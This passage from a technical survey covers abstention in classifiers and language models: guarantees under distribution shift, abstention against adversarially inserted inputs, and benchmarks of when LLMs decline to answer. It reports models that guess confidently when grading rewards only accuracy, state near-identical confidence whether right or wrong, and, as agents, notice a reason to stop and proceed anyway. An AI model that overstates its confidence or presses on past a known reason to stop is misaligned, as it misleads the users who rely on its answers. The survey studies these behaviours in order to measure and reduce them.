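Even with several supervisors, we can detect only the errors they don't share. Li and Cai prove this by adding a function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error, which leaves all the labels unchanged. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, although the best choice of supervisors may differ between them. In their example with two supervisors, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

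A few clean labels can be enough to choose the supervisors' weights. With m supervisors, true labels of −1 or 1, and unlimited unlabelled data, choosing the weights with n clean labels adds at most (m − 1)/n to the student's expected squared error, which is at most 0.01 for five supervisors and 400 clean labels. Lang and colleagues' classifier and Jung and colleagues' threshold also rely on answers from outside the model, and a designer can use such answers to check any filter. If a random sample of 300 kept labels contains no errors, the limit on the error rate is again 1%, but every label could still be wrong in a group that makes up 0.9% of the kept data.

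## Abstaining on inputs unlike the training data

A confidence threshold chosen on a calibration set is only known to keep errors within the limit for new inputs from the same source. If the inputs come from another hospital, a later year or an adversary, that guarantee no longer holds, and confidence scores may stay high even when the model is wrong.

Suppose all training inputs lie close to (1, 0), with label 1, or close to (−1, 0), with label 0. A linear model learns the boundary x₁ = 0 and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−4x₁)). Its confidence is 0.982 at (1, 0) and 0.999994 at (3, 12), which is three times as far from the boundary. Any confidence threshold that accepts the training inputs therefore accepts (3, 12). The rule "answer 1 if x₁ is above x₂/2" also fits the training data, but it gives (3, 12) the label 0. The data don't determine the label there, and the model's high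 confidence comes only from extending the boundary x₁ = 0 far beyond the training data.

The unanimous strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener would abstain at (3, 12), because classifiers in the version space disagree there. But for some classes of classifiers, it abstains on every input. A learner with access to the unlabelled test inputs can abstain less often, because it only has to account for disagreements that affect many of them.

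### Few errors on Q, few abstentions on P

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first guarantees for arbitrary test inputs. Their learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which may be completely different. The same unknown rule f\* in F labels both. The learner must meet two requirements with high probability:

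- it answers wrongly on at most a share ε of inputs from Q;
- it abstains on at most a share ε of inputs from P.

The first limits the error mass, not the selective risk. The second limits abstention on P, even though the system will run on Q, because no fixed limit on Q is possible. If P and Q don't overlap, the learner may have to abstain on all of Q. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the smallest share of inputs that would have to change to turn P into Q. If 30% would have to change and the learner abstains on 2% of P, it abstains on at most 32% of Q.

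Intervals on a line show why the unlabelled inputs help. Suppose 10,000 training inputs all have label 0. Any inputs with label 1 lie almost entirely within one gap between neighbouring training inputs, but the learner doesn't know which one. It can abstain in every gap that contains more than 100 of 10,000 test inputs and answer 0 elsewhere. It then makes at most 100 errors on the test set, or 1%. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain that many test inputs. Even if an adversary puts the test inputs in the widest gaps, those gaps contain only about 5.6% of P on average.

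### Searching for a rival classifier

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, called Rejectron, extends this idea to any class F with a finite VC dimension V:

1. Find a classifier h that fits the training data.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, abstain wherever c and h differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

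Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h can be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test set. If it were wrong on more, f\* would fit the training data and disagree with h often enough for the algorithm to continue. The algorithm never abstains on a training input, so by a standard VC argument it rarely abstains on new inputs from P.

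With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε and the abstention rate on P at most ε, for

ε = √(8V ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For lines in a plane, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples of each kind, this allows up to 32% errors and 16% abstentions. With a million of each, the limits are 3.7% and 1.9%. When P and Q are the same, an ordinary learner's error falls as V/n instead of √(V/n), up to logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

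Imperfect labels make the task harder. If the best classifier in F misclassifies a fraction η of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that errors on Q and abstentions on P both stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. Rejectron can handle Massart noise, but its proof then requires additional training examples, whose number grows like n².

A related guarantee covers an adversary who sees h and then replaces any of the test inputs. This adversary defeats every rule that decides whether to abstain without looking at the test set, because it can find one accepted error and repeat it. An experiment demonstrated this with classifiers trained on eight handwritten lower-case letters. Half of the test set was ordinary letters, and the other half was one misclassified example of each letter, repeated 3,000 times with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, trained for 70% coverage,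 accepted 76% of this test set. The paper gives SelectiveNet's error rate as 76.8%, which is too high for the mixture described, because the repeated errors would make up only about two thirds of its answers even if it had accepted them all.

SelectiveNet did well in a second test, in which capital letters replaced the repeated errors. It abstained on 46% of the mixture, compared with 21% of ordinary letters, and had an error rate of 0.8%. The researchers also tried a simple method related to Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and abstains on those that the classifier clearly identifies as test inputs. With a suitable threshold, this method made few errors on Q and rarely abstained on P in both tests.

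### The link with reliable learning

Step 2 of Rejectron is as hard as finding the classifier with the fewest errors on arbitrarily noisy labels. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade show that a reliable learner, which must avoid only one kind of error, is enough.

Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier h on P, then handles the inputs where h outputs 0 separately from those where it outputs 1. For the first group, it builds an artificial data set in which half the examples are training inputs with their real labels, nearly all 0, and half are test inputs labeled 1. A positive reliable learner then searches for a classifier that outputs 1 on as many of the test inputs as possible, but on almost none of the training inputs labeled 0. The system abstains wherever this classifier outputs 1 and repeats the search on the remaining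 inputs.

The argument again uses f\* as a candidate. f\* never outputs 1 on a training input with label 0, and among the test inputs in this group, it outputs 1 on exactly those that h gets wrong. As long as many of these remain, the reliable learner is guaranteed to find a region to remove. For ε = 0.01, the search takes at most about 920 rounds per group.

The inputs where h answers 1 have to be handled separately from the rest. Suppose F contains all lines through the origin, the training inputs are u and −u, and the test set also contains v and −v, which lie along a different line through the origin. The system should abstain on v and −v, but no line through the origin has both on one side and the training inputs on the other. Among the inputs where h answers 1, a line only has to separate v from u, and some line through the origin does.

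The reduction also works in reverse. Given data with arbitrary label noise, the inputs with label 0 become the training set and those with label 1 become the unlabelled test set. The best classifier without false positives, c\*, answers 0 on the whole training set, so it can serve as the true rule. A new classifier then answers 1 wherever a learner for arbitrary test inputs abstains or answers 1, and 0 elsewhere. The learner rarely abstains or answers 1 on the training set, so the new classifier has few false positives. The learner also rarely answers 0 on a test input where c\* answers 1, so the new classifier has few false negatives beyond those of c\*.

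The equivalence places the problem's difficulty between that of noise-free learning and learning with arbitrary noise. Parity rules, which answer 1 if an odd number of chosen bits are 1, are easy to learn here. The learner abstains on inputs that are not combinations of training inputs, and the training labels determine the answers for the rest. With random label noise, parities are so hard to learn that cryptographers rely on that difficulty. Rules that require several conditions to hold at once are easy to learn without noise. But an efficient learner for them under arbitrary shift would also solve a problem open since 1984, learning rules that combine several such lists of conditions with "or".

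### Refusing a whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies a coarser form of abstention, in which the learner either rejects the entire test set or returns a classifier that answers every input. With high probability, the learner must accept if the test distribution Q equals the training distribution P, and any classifier it returns must have an error rate of at most ε on Q. If a tenth of a hospital's scans show a new disease, a learner that can abstain on single inputs may set aside those scans, while a testable learner may have to reject the whole set.

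Any learner of the first kind yields one of the second, which can refuse whenever too many test inputs lead to abstention. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the surprising converse for the case where P can be any distribution. When a testable learner refuses, it has told a batch of test inputs from a batch of training inputs. Replacing the inputs in the batch one at a time yields a test for single inputs that is slightly better than guessing. Their method combines many such tests to divide the input space into three kinds of region:

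- where the testable learner accepts, the system uses its classifier;
- where nearly all inputs come from Q, the system abstains;
- where nearly all inputs come from P, the system can give any answer, because test inputs rarely fall there.

Refusing whole test sets is therefore no easier in general, and the hardness results for single inputs carry over, including those for halfspaces.

One way around them is to let the learner request labels for points of its choosing before it sees the test set. For a halfspace through the origin, the learner can then estimate the weight vector w\* to within γ/3, for any γ. It can safely accept an input of length 1 that lies at least 2γ/3 from the estimated boundary, because the error in the estimate changes that distance by at most γ/3. Abstaining by geometric margin, which failed in the opening example, therefore works on any test distribution once the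 learner knows the boundary's direction accurately. The method rescales the inputs so that enough of them lie far from the boundary, then repeats on the rest, as in learning halfspaces from noisy labels.

Knowing that P is well behaved also helps. If training inputs are Gaussian, a learner can estimate a halfspace through the origin accurately from random examples, so only inputs in a thin wedge around the boundary are doubtful. A testable learner checks that few test inputs fall in the wedge. The learner in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) instead abstains inside the wedge, which requires no test inputs. For richer classes, the 2023 testable learner compares averages, squares and higher moments of the test inputs with those of P, and rejects the test set if they differ.

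*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that abstains on individual inputs for similar classes of functions. After training a classifier, the algorithm takes the accepted test inputs with a given predicted label and searches for a polynomial whose average is much larger on them than on the corresponding training inputs. It then abstains where the polynomial is large, and repeats. If the target error and abstention rates are fixed, the running time is polynomial in the number of features for any function of a fixed number of halfspaces.

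Their guarantee weakens when labels are imperfect, because the error limit on Q includes the best classifiers' training error divided by η, the share of P on which the learner may abstain. Suppose one classifier is best both on P alone and on P and Q together, and errs on 0.1% of P. The relevant term is then 2 × 0.1%/η, which is 4% for η = 5% and 20% for η = 1%.

### Inputs inserted into a random stream

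So far the learner has had clean training data and a large batch of test inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies an online version, in which inputs arrive one at a time for T rounds. Each input is either a random draw from P or one that an adversary has inserted. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, but never learns which inputs were inserted. Its total error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on random inputs, so abstaining on an inserted input adds no error.

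A learner that must always answer can fail even for thresholds on a line, because the adversary can keep inserting inputs between the closest known 0 and the closest known 1. For thresholds, the unanimous strategy makes no errors and abstains on an average of at most 2 ln T random inputs over T rounds, or about 28 in a million rounds. But for intervals, it again abstains on every input while all labels are 0.

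If the learner knows P, it can measure its remaining uncertainty more finely. Let ρ_k be the probability that the classifiers still in the version space can label k random inputs from P in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the size of the region of disagreement. The algorithm starts with k = V. For each new input, it calculates what ρ_k would become under either label. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρ_k, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value, so a wrong answer cuts ρ_k by at least 40%. When ρ_k falls to T^(−k), the algorithm moves on to k − 1, and at k = 1 it follows the unanimous strategy.

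Suppose the classifiers are intervals, so V = 2, and P is uniform on [0, 1]. At first ρ₂ = 1, because an interval can contain both, either or neither of any two points. If the first input is 0.3 and its label is 1, every remaining interval contains 0.3, and two points can have all four labellings only if they lie on opposite sides of it, which has probability 0.42. If the label is 0, the points must lie on the same side, which has probability 0.58. The learner therefore answers 0. If that is wrong, the learner makes one error but finds out that the interval contains 0.3, so it doesn't have to abstain as the unanimous strategy would.

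Goel and colleagues prove that this learner gives at most V² ln T wrong answers and abstains on at most 6V random inputs on average. Wrong answers are few because each one shrinks ρ_k by a fixed factor. Abstentions on random inputs are also rare. If both labels leave ρ_k large, the new input and k random ones can often be labelled in every possible way. That would make ρ_(k+1) large, but the algorithm reaches level k only after ρ_(k+1) has become tiny. For intervals and a million rounds, the limits are 55 wrong answers and 12 abstentions on random inputs, however many inputs the adversary inserts. The theorem assumes that the learner can calculate these probabilities exactly.

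### When the learner does not know P

Goel and colleagues show that, for classes with V = 1, a learner that doesn't know P can achieve a total error of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that √T is unavoidable for some of these classes.

The inputs are the nodes of a large tree, and each classifier answers 1 on the nodes of one path from the root to a leaf and 0 on all others. The adversary picks a path at random and divides time into about √T blocks of √T rounds. In each block, every input is a random child of the current path node. One of the roughly √T children continues the path and has label 1, and the rest have label 0. In the next block, the inputs are children of the node labeled 1. Only one block, chosen at random, contains true draws from P. The adversary inserts the inputs in all the other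 blocks, and they look exactly like the true draws.

Whether the learner abstains or answers 0, its expected error is therefore of order 1/√T per round and √T in total. If it abstains, there is a chance of about 1/√T that the round belonged to the random block, where abstentions count as errors. If it answers 0, the label is 1 with a chance of about 1/√T, unless the path node has already appeared in this block. That exception reduces the error by only a constant factor, because there is a 37% chance that the path node never appears in the block. For a million rounds, the proof sketch gives a total error of about 370, while a learner that knew P could keep it to about 20, because it would know which block counts and could safely abstain in all the others.

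For halfspaces in the plane, Edelman and Goel give a learner with a total error of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, or 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner scores every group of three earlier examples by how much doubt remains about them, and answers only if a mistake would reduce the total score by a set amount. Edelman and Goel contrast this with a 2021 result by Blum and colleagues, who showed that halfspaces in the plane can't be learned robustly without abstention if an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to mislead the learner on a particular input.

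Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, cover every class with a finite VC dimension V. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, combines many weak learners that estimate the probabilities ρ_k from past inputs. For any α between 0 and 1/3, it gives at most about T^(3α) wrong answers and wrongly abstains on about V²·T^(1−α) random inputs. They also prove that, for some classes with V = 1, any learner must give at least T^α/32 wrong answers or make at least T^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions against some adversary.

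The table compares the two for a million rounds, leaving out V, constants and logarithms.

| Wrong answers | Wrong abstentions, AbstainBoost | Wrong abstentions, lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 215,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 31,600 | 31,600 | 32 |

For V = 1, an algorithm from the 2023 paper matches the lower limit up to logarithmic factors. For larger V, it is not known whether the gap between the last two columns can be closed. In the last row, the omitted logarithmic factor is about 80. Including it makes the limit on abstentions larger than the number of rounds, and this remains true until T reaches several hundred million.

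The general result assumes an adversary that chooses its inserted inputs in advance. Yu and Blanchard extend it to an adversary that reacts to the learner's answers for linear classifiers with any number of features, but it is not known whether this is possible for every class. A variant of AbstainBoost has nearly the same guarantees when the learner sees the correct label only for inputs it answers, which is closer to practice in systems where nobody checks the inputs it abstains on.

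### Measured results under natural shift

Natural changes in the data may be milder than an adversary's, but they affect several kinds of input at once. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) distinguishes errors on ordinary inputs, on altered inputs such as corrupted photographs, and on inputs whose true class isn't among the possible labels. The classifier is always wrong on the last kind, so detecting them is useful. But a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still accept familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and might reject altered inputs that it gets right. Liang and colleagues therefore draw a single risk-coverage curve for all three kinds of input together.

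They compared scores that work with any trained network. Softmax scores depend on the overall scale of the logits, as temperature scaling showed, so they tested two scores based on the logits themselves, the logit gap and a form of geometric margin. These were more reliable than softmax scores across a range of data sets and classifiers, including under moderate shifts. A score can still rank errors better than other scores on typical altered images but fail on an input far from all training data, like the one in the opening example. The comparison also doesn't show how to choose a threshold. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, classifiers fell further below perfect ordering as the shift grew, which suggests that a threshold set on data from before the shift would often be too lenient.

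*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how much such guarantees can weaken on data unlike the training data. It tested 12 methods that predict a number with a 95% interval, on seven engineering data sets. The hardest tests included concrete older than any in the training data, and an air-quality sensor that moved from autumn into winter. On data like the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time. In the hardest tests, the 11 methods that always give an interval averaged between 40% and 75%. Tuning a method on the old data did not show whether it would improve in those tests.

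The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data and abstains, returning no finite interval, when too few examples do. On the inputs it answered, its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but it abstained on 85% of inputs in the hardest tests. On the five data sets where the new inputs lay beyond the training range, it abstained on 98% of inputs, which is reasonable because the calibration data contain almost no information about them. Even so, its intervals contained the true value for only 67% of the few concrete samples it answered. The method compares only inputs, so it can't detect a change in how the outcome depends on them. The guarantees for arbitrary Q have the same limitation, since they assume that one rule labels both the training and the test inputs.

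## Abstention in language models

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes text, and many different texts can be correct. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" answer the same question equally well, so there is no single decision boundary from which to measure a distance. A judge, often another language model, has to check whether an answer is correct.

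A question may also have no right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight, so any definite dose is a guess. The classifier f is wrong on this input whatever it outputs, and only the selection function g can prevent the error, by abstaining.

### Scores for generated text

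A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The product of these is the probability of the whole text, which is a poor confidence score because it falls with length and because the probability of one answer is split among its different wordings. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.25, "The capital is Paris" 0.20 and "Lyon" 0.25. The three wordings that name Paris have a total probability of 0.75, but the most probable one has only 0.30. Longer answers have far too many possible wordings to add up.

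A system can avoid this problem by asking the model whether it can answer correctly, then comparing the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". It can also sample several answers and check whether they agree in meaning. Agreement is a good sign that the answer is right when the model's wrong answers vary. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1, two samples agree 22% of the time, and 73% of those agreements are right. If a single wrong answer has the remaining probability of 0.6, two samples agree 52% of the time, but only 31% of those agreements are right.

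Many systems have the model state its confidence as a number. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the number may barely differ between right and wrong answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, found that a model trained only to give correct answers stated an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

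A designer with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the model's answer will be right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models carry information about whether a problem is solvable, even when the models fail to abstain. Whichever score the designer uses, they can set the threshold on a calibration set as before, with a binomial or conformal limit on errors.

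### How grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if known. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training data. The researchers prove that after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, its error rate on such facts will be roughly at least the share of them that appear only once in the data. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

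Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is positive only if p is above t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty and the expected score is p, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined grade this way.

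This is Chow's rule. Subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying by 1 − t gives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and c = 1 − t for an abstention. Chow's rule abstains when the best answer's probability is at most 1 − c, which is t. Grading with no penalty for errors sets c = 1, so an abstention has the same loss as an error.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

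| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no grading rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no grading rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told always to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. It then answers questions it would otherwise have left blank, which make up about 62% of the test, but its accuracy rises by only 5.8 percentage points. Only about one in eleven of these extra guesses is right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

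One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These questions have no known answer, are based on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, are out of date, lack necessary information or leave the user's intention unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and mainly measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. They used a small language model to classify each response as an abstention or not, and it was right on 88% of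 a sample that people had labelled.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science problems, the subjects of their training, when the researchers had removed information needed for a solution.

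Longer reasoning did not improve abstention either. Raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased accuracy on answerable problems, but abstention stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward causes this by favouring definite answers. This fits the grading argument, because rewarding only correct answers is equivalent to a test with t = 0.

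*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction. More reasoning effort lowered abstention in the GPT 5.4 family, and model size made little difference. Across six models, the average abstention rate was 41.3% when the object named in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects.

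### Results for models in late 2026

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), published in October, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from almost nothing to well over half:

| Model | Abstained, right answer present |
|---|---|
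| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Ideally, a model would abstain on every question whose right answer has been removed from the options. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Astra still picked a wrong option on about 26% of the questions without a right answer, and the two ChatGPT 5.6 models did so on at least 89%.

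Astra abstains often, and its abstentions are also only a weak sign that the right answer is missing. If half of the questions lacked a right answer, only 54% of its abstentions would be on those questions. Abstaining when the right answer is present is reasonable if the model can't identify it, so these rates alone don't show how many correct answers Astra lost by abstaining. The models differ much more in how often they abstain than in how well they detect a missing answer.

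*AgentAbstain* (July 2026) tests slightly older models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions. In one group of tests, the reason to stop appeared only during the task. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained in 79.4% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 67.7% and the open model Kimi K2.5 in 48.5%. For all 15 models, the most common failure was to observe the reason and proceed anyway. Judging from the percentages, each model had only about 97 runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

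### Stopping during reasoning

A system that abstains before the model starts writing saves the most computation, but it can use only the question to decide. Waiting for the full answer gives it more information but saves no computation. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that decides after every token whether to abstain. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed r for abstaining, so r plays the same role as t in the grading argument. Let V be the chance that the finished answer will be right, given the question and the text so far. The system stops and abstains as soon as V falls below r.

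A small probe estimates V from the model's internal activations. It is trained on many finished answers to predict, at every token, whether the final answer will be right. With exact values of V, the rule's average reward is always at least as high as that of never abstaining.

But the rule can stop too early because it doesn't account for information that the next few tokens may provide. Suppose r = 0.5 and an attempted solution has a 40% chance of success, but the next step will show whether it works. Stopping now earns 0.5, while continuing for one step and then deciding earns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, an average of 0.7. Davidov and colleagues account for this loss when they compare their rule with rules that decide at a fixed position. They also prove that their rule is optimal if the model is optimal. Such a model would be right whenever a right answer exists,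 so the theorem has little bearing on real models.

They tested the rule on two models with about 4 and 7 billion parameters. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, it did much better than rules that decide at one fixed position:

| Model | Accuracy, no abstention | Best fixed-position rule, 90% abstention | Dynamic rule, 90% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
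| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On easier school problems, where both models were right 87–88% of the time, abstaining on 10% raised accuracy on the rest to 92%. Abstaining only on problems the models would have got wrong would have raised it to about 97%. Deciding when to abstain by asking the models whether they could answer correctly was often no better than never abstaining.

The dynamic rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as a probe that decides before the first token at 10% abstention, and 92–95% as many at 90% abstention. If all answers were equally long, the rule would save about 6–9% of all tokens at 10% abstention and 83–86% at 90%.

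### Checking scientific claims against evidence

A system can check an answer against documents instead of relying on the model's own confidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a language model splits a scientific claim or question into conditions that must hold, and a separate model estimates how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition, and the system abstains when this score is low.

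The paper's abstract reports that abstention substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage, but its results table shows this for only one of the two tasks. These are the selective risks for two of the six models:

| Task and model | 100% coverage | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Flan-T5 | 60.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
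| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, all six models had a higher error rate at 80% and 90% coverage than at full coverage. The score may be the cause, because one clearly supported condition is enough to make it high, even if there is no evidence for or against the others.

The improvement on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, doesn't show whether the system can tell true claims from false ones. With the evidence check switched off, the system gave every claim its default label, "not enough information", and scored 100%, which is possible only if every test claim had that label.

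### Training models to hand questions to people

Luo and colleagues' July 2026 paper trains a language model to rank its answers so that people can take over the doubtful ones. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), has the model answer a batch of questions several times and state its confidence each time. It then ranks all n answers from least to most confident. The answer at rank k gets the weight

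1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1).

Each answer has a weight that is added to the model's score if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. With five answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, so the most confident error is penalized about eleven times as heavily as the least confident one. The weights come from AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. AURC only penalizes errors, and the researchers added the reward for right answers to give the model more to learn from.

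They compared this reward with two others on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require combining several facts:

| Training reward | Calibration error | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The model trained for calibration is by far the best calibrated, but RLSR ranks its answers better. RLSR also has the lowest AURC on six datasets unlike the training questions.

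A model may have to leave most questions to people to reach a target accuracy. In a test on medical exam questions, the models were right 57–59% of the time, and the researchers set a target of 75%. The RLSR model reached 78.9% accuracy by answering only 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3% coverage), 30 of them correctly. With so few answers, the 95% binomial upper bound on its error rate is about 35%, so the result doesn't establish that the model meets the 25% error limit.

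RLSR leaves the threshold to the designer. Other methods train the model to decide when to abstain, using a fixed penalty for errors that users with different needs can't change later. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains a model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. According to the paper, an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed to produce different behaviour for different targets.

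### The cost in answerable questions

Critics of trained abstention worry that models will abstain on questions they could have answered. This can happen under the grading formula when a model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If t = 0.75 and such a model is right on 40% of questions, it averages −1.4 points per question by always answering and 0 by always abstaining, so training on this score favours abstaining on everything. Abstention recall has the same weakness, since a model that always abstains gets 100%.

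Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without significantly lowering precision. But precision depends on how many of the test questions are unanswerable, so a user who mostly asks answerable questions would see more needless abstentions.

The SimpleQA experiments allow a direct count of right answers lost and errors avoided. The researchers had each of the four models answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The wrong-answer rates below follow from the published scores:

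| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 3.3 |

The check discards some right answers, as the critics expect. It is still worthwhile for all four models if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, it stops being worthwhile when the penalty falls below about half a point.

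The loss can be larger when some questions are unanswerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), not the paper of the same title by Abdaljalil and colleagues, tests models that read images as well as text. It counts a stated confidence of 3 or lower as an abstention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone correctly answered 66.2% of answerable questions and abstained on 52.8% of unanswerable ones. A system of several agents working in sequence on the same model abstained on 90.7% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 46.2% of the answerable ones. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, the multi-agent system is better only when more than about 35% of questions are unanswerable.
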